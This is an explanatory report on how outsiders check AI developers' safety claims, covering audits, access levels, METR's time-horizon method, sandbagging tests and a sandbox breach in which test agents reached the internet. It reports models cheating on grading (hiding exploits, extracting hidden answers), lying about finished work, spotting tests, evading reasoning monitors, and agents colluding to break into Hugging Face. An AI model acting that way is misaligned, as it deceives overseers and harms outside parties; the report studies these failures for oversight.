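# Independent Verification of AI Companies' Safety Claims: Sandbox Tests, Safety Frameworks and Outside Audits

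## What AI companies claim about safety and who checks it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. When they release a model, they also publish statements about its safety, for example that it could not substitute for the rare experts who might design a new biological weapon. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Independent verification means checking such a claim with evidence and judgment that the developer does not control.

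Companies still do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). That may change. On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). How much an auditor could establish depends on what the company has claimed and what it lets the auditor see.

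### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model that the company released in September, contains an example of each kind.

1. The model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not as having the further abilities that matter for novel ones.
2. The model does not tend to misbehave. Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developer did not intend, at "low".
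3. A safeguard works. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a jailbreak being a way of prompting a model past its safeguards.
4. The company follows its own rules. Anthropic says that it tested the model's risks as its own written policies outline.

Claims about a model's abilities, its tendencies, its safeguards and the company's own conduct need different evidence. An ability claim concerns the most a model can do, so its reliability depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's strongest performance. A low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model. Claims about tendencies are hard to test because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. A claim that testers found no serious jailbreak is of little use to readers unless they know who looked, for how long and with what tools. Testing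 the model cannot settle whether the company kept to its rules, because the evidence for that lies in company records and in what the staff know.

Companies also revise or abandon claims. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus card. It cited incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI can hardly claim that this model lacks dangerous hacking ability, so the case for releasing it has to rest on the model's conduct and the safeguards around it.

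### How the claims reach the public

Most of the evidence comes from sandbox evaluations, which test a model in an artificial environment that should have no connection to real systems or users. The developer summarizes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), hallucinations, health advice and whether the models obey restrictions. The developer also writes its own safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model crosses one.

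A risk report goes further and uses evidence to argue how large a risk is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its main case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the "Limitations" section concedes that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. The reviewers of this risk assessment include Claude, Anthropic's own model.

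The companies write all of these documents and often summarize outside testers' work in a single line. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That may well be right, but it is Anthropic's description of METR's findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards often omit the outside evaluators' methods and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

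### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, so a company that has commissioned a few evaluations can sound as if it had passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as putting a set of virology questions to a model. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and use "assessment" to cover either activity or both together. In an audit, as they define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit must therefore reach a conclusion that others can rely on, while an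 evaluation may produce only a number.

For frontier AI, they also require deep and secure access to non-public information. In January 2026 they judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, but they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

In its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses its own terms for three functions of outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

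In confirmation, an outside reviewer examines the developer's own work. The reviewer may re-run the developer's tests, ask whether they measure the right thing (a bioweapons test may measure only general microbiology knowledge), or review the reasoning that led from the results to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these checks have limits. Re-running a test may require a near-identical model and the exact prompts, which are hard to get. A review of the methods cannot catch mistakes that arise only when the test runs, and a review of the reasoning covers the design on paper rather than the system in operation.

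Robustness means that the outsider uses different methods from the developer's, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means that the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra hands, which the Forum itself describes as less about evaluating claims. If a system card includes the phrase "external experts took part", it could refer to supplementation alone, in which case no outsider has checked the developer's claims.

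In a 2025 confirmation exercise, outside reviewers assessed experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The experiments tested whether a malicious actor could retrain the model into something dangerous, and few outsiders had the infrastructure to run them. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI shared its methods and results with the reviewers over several weeks, changed the final procedure in response, and published its reasons for declining some recommendations. The reviewers influenced the work, which is more than many outside checks achieve, but they did not run the experiments themselves.

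### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for describing auditors' access. With black-box access, an auditor can enter inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), activations (the intermediate values it computes) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and fine-tune it (train it further). "De facto" white-box access lets the auditor run the same procedures on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including source code, training data, documents and internal test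 results.

The ability to query a model is the least access an outside tester can have. Querying can disprove a safety claim by producing a failure, but it cannot prove that no failures exist, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries supports a guarantee without further assumptions. A clean result therefore rules out little beyond the failures that the tester's questions and attacks would have brought out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box testing, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system will behave, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than deeper access. But that paper also treats black-box testing as a minimum.

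Test results also depend heavily on which version of the model the tester queries. A "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, lets the tester tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to.

The next step is to see the model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, but it helps an evaluator distinguish a real limit from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI let several outside organisations see GPT-5's reasoning. This lets them rule out sandbagging that the model plans in writing, but not sandbagging that it plans without writing it down. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in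 some tests.

Checkpoints are saved versions of a model from different points in training. An outsider who can sample from several of them could see whether a bad behavior faded gradually or vanished late, perhaps just after the developer trained the model to pass the test. Checkpoints also matter because the tested version of a model may differ from the released one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of one Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version the company released. A low score for that early version would be reassuring about the release, but if the early version had been weaker, a low score would not have ruled out a higher score for the release.

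Auditors with access to a model's weights can search for failures much more effectively. They can use gradients to compute attacks instead of guessing at them, and can find strings of apparent gibberish that no human would think to type. Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it; Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They also describe how a model's internals could help show that it does not pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect conversations in which it did not. If no classifier could read the user's politics from the model's internal state, that would be stronger evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to them. White-box access can therefore help rule out dormant abilities and hidden failures, though nobody yet knows how to analyse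 a large model thoroughly. Casper and colleagues class access to source code as "outside-the-box" access, and its main use is to spare auditors from rebuilding the developer's set-up.

Documents and interviews can provide evidence that testing the model cannot. An outsider who reads the internal test results can rule out selective reporting, at least for the tests on file. Governance records and conversations with staff are the main way to check whether a company followed its own rules, and Brundage and colleagues include both in the access that auditors should have. A company attestation, which is a formal statement confirming something the evaluator cannot establish independently, is a weak substitute. For example, Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

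Most evaluators have had only the access an ordinary user has, and those with more have had little time to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra but got four, NPR reports. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deep access for a short time may be less useful than it sounds.

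### Should companies assess themselves?

The case for self-assessment is decent. A developer's staff know how they built the model and have the hardware for expensive experiments. They can also test throughout training and fix what they find. By contrast, a policy researcher told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Secrecy is also a serious concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's architecture, that notes on how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive material, using measures such as on-site work and confidentiality agreements. They add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater leak risk, since competitors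 regularly try to hire them.

The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money by releasing it, which is a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Developers can also report selectively without lying. For example, publishing only the results obtained with safeguards switched on makes a system look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Thresholds leave room for judgment as well. Writing about Anthropic's latest card, thezvi complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel whether the model has crossed a line. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but disputes one.

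Companies know their own models well and can test them quickly, which is a good reason for them to run tests but not for them to be the only judges of the results. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal work and do not replace it, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". The difficulty with this limit is who decides what is necessary. Outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has identified problems before release, which developers then addressed.

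### Four questions

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is one origin of this debate. AI companies were then publishing ethics principles that nobody outside could check. The report, many of whose contributors worked at OpenAI or in universities, proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. It gave the example of airline passengers, who trust the laws, institutions and technology around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. The report set out ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, rewards for finding flaws and secure hardware, and OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of them. It also recommended a task force on auditing, since someone would have to bear the cost and auditors would need incentives to be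 accurate.

Those problems are still open, and four questions help to tell a strong outside check from a weak one.

- Who chose the question? An outsider can do flawless work on a test that the company picked because it expected to pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria.
- What was accessible? This includes the version of the model, the depth of access, the documents and the number of days.
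- Who controlled publication? OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. They must submit their work for written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI says the review is there to protect confidential information and factual accuracy.
- Who paid? OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, never contingent on the results, and some decline it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms. The testing company Gray Swan says it funds its public ratings itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. It has also developed a dozen safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it rates.

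## What a sandbox test shows: the GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol evaluations

Even an outside evaluator with good access, enough time and no stake in the answer still has to turn a model's behavior in a sandbox into a meaningful number. Three OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are useful examples. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the published evaluations of these three are detailed enough to follow from the first run to the conclusion.

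### From a run to a published number

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR assembles the tasks. It has over a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each one has been solved. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
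2. It chooses a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Staff try the model on a small development set first and fix failures that come from the set-up rather than the model.
3. It sets a budget of time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model then gets six independent runs at each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all.
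4. A program scores the runs.
5. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens.
6. METR fits a curve to the corrected scores, reads off the time horizon and decides whether it can stand behind the figure.

The curve in the last step is logistic. If a task takes people t hours and the model's time horizon is h hours, the model's predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

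A model's chance of success can differ greatly between tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

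The estimate becomes less reliable near the top of the range, because a model that solves almost every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

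### Scoring a model that cheats

The human review in step 5 can change the result more than any other step. Automatic scoring initially gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that does not show the ability being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate was about 6 hours without those successes.

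The review of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was inconclusive. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

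| What METR did with the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheat as a failure can understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly but found an easier way. Counting it as a success gives the model as much credit for stealing the answer as for working it out. This makes some sense for some threats, since a model that can break into the grading system has shown some skill at breaking into systems. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

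METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but after its own measurement failed, METR relied partly on numbers from the company it was meant to check.

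METR thinks the cheating rate can also change with the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, so a different evaluator could see more or less cheating on similar tasks.

### Harness, budget and lower bounds

A poor harness can hide a model's ability. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a run gets longer. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underrated the model even if they scored every run correctly.

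The token budget can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into step by step. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget on a range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget tested.

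OpenAI says in GPT-5.5's system card that the model's results also kept improving up to UK AISI's limits of 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and 50 million on narrower tasks. In one attempt out of ten, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.4 had not completed it. An attacker can keep trying, and at that rate one success takes ten attempts on average if the attempts are independent. Whether that is alarming depends on what ten attempts cost, so OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

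These results show why a failed attempt to draw out an ability gives only a lower bound. If a model completes a task honestly, the tester knows that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that harness, budget and set of prompts. A company that says its model lacks a dangerous ability needs an upper bound, which testing does not supply directly. At best, a tester can use the strongest set-up that a capable attacker might plausibly have and keep raising the budget to see whether the results level off. If they level off well below the danger threshold, the company's claim becomes believable. GPT-5.5's hacking results had not levelled off.

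There is a limit to how large a budget evaluators should allow. OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. A larger budget can also make measurement harder. UK AISI found that without a token cap, the models it tested would succeed so often that it could no longer calculate their time horizons reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Figures obtained under a cap are fine for comparing models, but they should not be treated as the most a model can do.

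A safeguard may also pass a test only because the attack was weak. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that continued the attack over multiple turns. A tester who typed in prompts one at a time might have reported that the safeguards worked. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the updated safeguards are better.

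### When the model recognises the test

Besides the difficulty of getting a model to do its best, evaluators face the possibility that it will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. A model is more likely to get away with this if it can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during tests, using software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only until the test ended.

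Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It gave the model tests on which high scores might lead its developers to remove an ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% on one test, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and 100% on two others.

Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the incentive, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and in some the model explicitly identified a test for sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%, so the incentive itself apparently prompted the suspicion.

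GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it does not sandbag, or because it recognised a test of honesty and gave the honest answers that such a test rewards. It scored 99.6%, so even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, it still got about 99% of those right. The result therefore holds up well, but only if the model writes down its suspicions whenever it has them.

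Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing abilities, so this kind of test can catch the behaviour in at least some models. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that sandbagged on none of Apollo's tasks of this type. Over the same period, however, the models became more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test. Across all of Apollo's samples, the rate rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex to 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the models sandbagged less because their behaviour improved or because they got better at spotting tests.

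A model can recognise a test and still fail it. When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Models can also guess wrong about what a tester wants. In one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what Apollo was measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples, according to the trade publication Forkast.

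What a model writes gives only a minimum estimate of its awareness of being tested, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation looked like part of a benchmark or like somebody's actual work. Each transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model judged it to be a test.

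The researchers then calculated how often a model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. In every company's line of models, the newest one did best.

It is hard to measure how well models can spot a test. Questions that work well on one model can work badly on another and make it look less aware than it is. The source of the "real" conversations matters too. Every model, whichever company built it, rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions and transcripts could distort the results by more than the models differed from one another. They developed corrections for both problems, but they still assume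 that a model answers honestly when asked whether it can spot a test. A model that sandbags on other tests could also sandbag on this one.

Their benchmark also measures whether models can tell a test from real use, but not whether they act on it. Some evidence suggests that they do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety-relevant tasks changed. Such experiments require white-box access. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the institute gave models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell this scenario from real use, and whether they tended to. UK AISI raises another concern, largely separate from test recognition, that a sophisticated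 model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The institute's current method might miss this.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misconduct in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR would worry more about a future model that behaved much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes sense, but it leaves developers with no obvious way to get a clearly good result from a behaviour test, since even good behaviour may cast doubt on the test.

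### What 300 clean runs can prove

Some of this can be put into numbers. Suppose a tester runs a model n times and never sees the harmful behaviour. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

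A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs. With small samples, the bound is much higher and the approximation is too rough to use. Ten clean runs out of ten give an exact bound of 26%.

Now suppose the model suppresses the harmful behaviour whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share q of the runs. Those runs would have been clean whatever the model does in real use, so they tell the tester nothing. Only n(1 − q) runs are left, and the bound becomes

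3/(n(1 − q))

If the model recognises half the tests (q = 0.5), 300 clean runs give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. If it recognises 90% of them (q = 0.9), the bound is 10%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives a bound.

These values of q are illustrative. Apollo's 52% counts samples in which the model expressed suspicion, whether or not that suspicion changed its behaviour, so it is not an estimate of q. The *EvalDetectBench* scores don't estimate q either, because they measure what models can recognise when asked.

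The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which 300 variations on one prompt are not, that they are representative of real use, and that the tester notices every failure. It further assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test, and that its chance of recognising a test doesn't depend on how much reason it has to misbehave. Apollo's results cast doubt on the last assumption, since the model became suspicious only when it had a reason to misbehave. If the scenarios most likely to provoke bad behaviour are also the easiest to recognise as tests, the true failure rate could be well above the calculated bound.

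Recognition has a limited effect when q is moderate, and a tester who suspects that q is 0.5 can compensate by doubling the number of runs. When q is close to 1, more runs don't help, and the tester needs more realistic tests or evidence from real use.

### From the sandbox to real use

Even a model that has not detected that it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. The stakes, the length of the work and the people involved differ between a test and real use. A sandbox can also leak, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in.

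A sandbox test can overstate or understate a model's dangerous abilities. UK AISI's cyber ranges lack many features of real networks, including defensive tools, so a success there may overstate the threat to a well-defended bank. For this reason, UK AISI judged only that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, and only once it had got inside. The token cap, however, may cause the test to understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Evaluators cannot calculate how far these errors offset each other.

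METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and a program can mark the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His criticism is too harsh if the purpose is to compare models, because METR gives them all the same tasks, but it is a fair warning against reading "11 hours" as a day and a half of somebody's job. METR makes much the same point itself, and found in follow-up work that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

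Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's records show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. The records come from the companies, so they need checking too.

METR has tried to close the gap with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements in November under a title that describes the models' abilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, which is slower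 and leaves more room for disagreement.

A developer can also build a test from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.4, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and checked those replies for disallowed content. This makes the test more representative of real use and probably harder for the model to recognise as a test. OpenAI concedes that the method is imperfect because usage changes over time and the full context of a conversation is hard to reconstruct. The earlier replies also still come from the old model, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model persisted even when they replaced the last nine messages. Outsiders can repeat such a test only if the company shares its users' conversations.

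Sandbox tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety.

### What reports should disclose

A reader can judge a test result only if the report explains how the evaluator got it. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that reports begin with the claim under test: that a model has a certain ability, that a safeguard withstands a certain attack, or that one model outperforms another. They should then describe the following, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

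- the tasks, in enough detail to show which skills or failures they test
- the system, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, in tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods of elicitation, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for reward hacking, sandbagging, evaluation awareness, refusals and contamination (the model having seen the answers beforehand), and how confirmed cases changed the score

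These are good recommendations. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the last one matters, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known how much that figure depended on one scoring decision. OpenAI also wants outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex. That should reduce the risk of underrating the models, though it makes the evaluator partly dependent on the developer's software.

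STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers proposed in 2025, covers similar points for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It calls for developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance, how the model compares with human experts, and how the results affected their conclusions about risk. The last item is valuable because a company can report a score in full without saying what score would have worried it.

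Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public learned from an AEF-1 disclosure how few days SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra.

Disclosure has limits, however, because readers who learn that the budget was too small still do not know what the model would have done with a larger one. Reviewers can also report only the cheating they caught. OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, where evaluation awareness distorts results most.

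OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it could be published. METR says it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also says that this kind of evaluation cannot show whether continued training is simply making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

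## When test agents reached the open internet: the Hugging Face break-in and its investigation

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating. OpenAI later established that on the same day, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken administrator control of a service inside its research network. (An agent is a model that acts on its own over many steps, for example by running commands.) About two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

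In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

### The sequence of events

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

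- **26–27 June.** Agents gain administrator access to the internal service. A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run in which agents are leaving one another messages. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity knocks the service out. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the service and close the holes they know about. Testing resumes on 7 July.
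- **8 July.** Agents reach the public internet again and start a new message board.
- **10–13 July.** Agents find Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, then break into the company's production systems and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. It has reported the attack to law enforcement but does not know who is responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
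- **19–21 July.** A new alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym tests. On 20 July staff find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies match their evidence. OpenAI goes public the next day.
- **26 August.** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs.

Hugging Face therefore went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

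OpenAI had plenty of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sets out. Agents had found an unauthorised route to the internet by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this at about the time it happened. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was, but it concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's comfort in June was only partly justified, because OpenAI's staff noticed the misbehaving agents but let the run continue.

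### The outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was working for it under contract. They planned to stay two days, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their data. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

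OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

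OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

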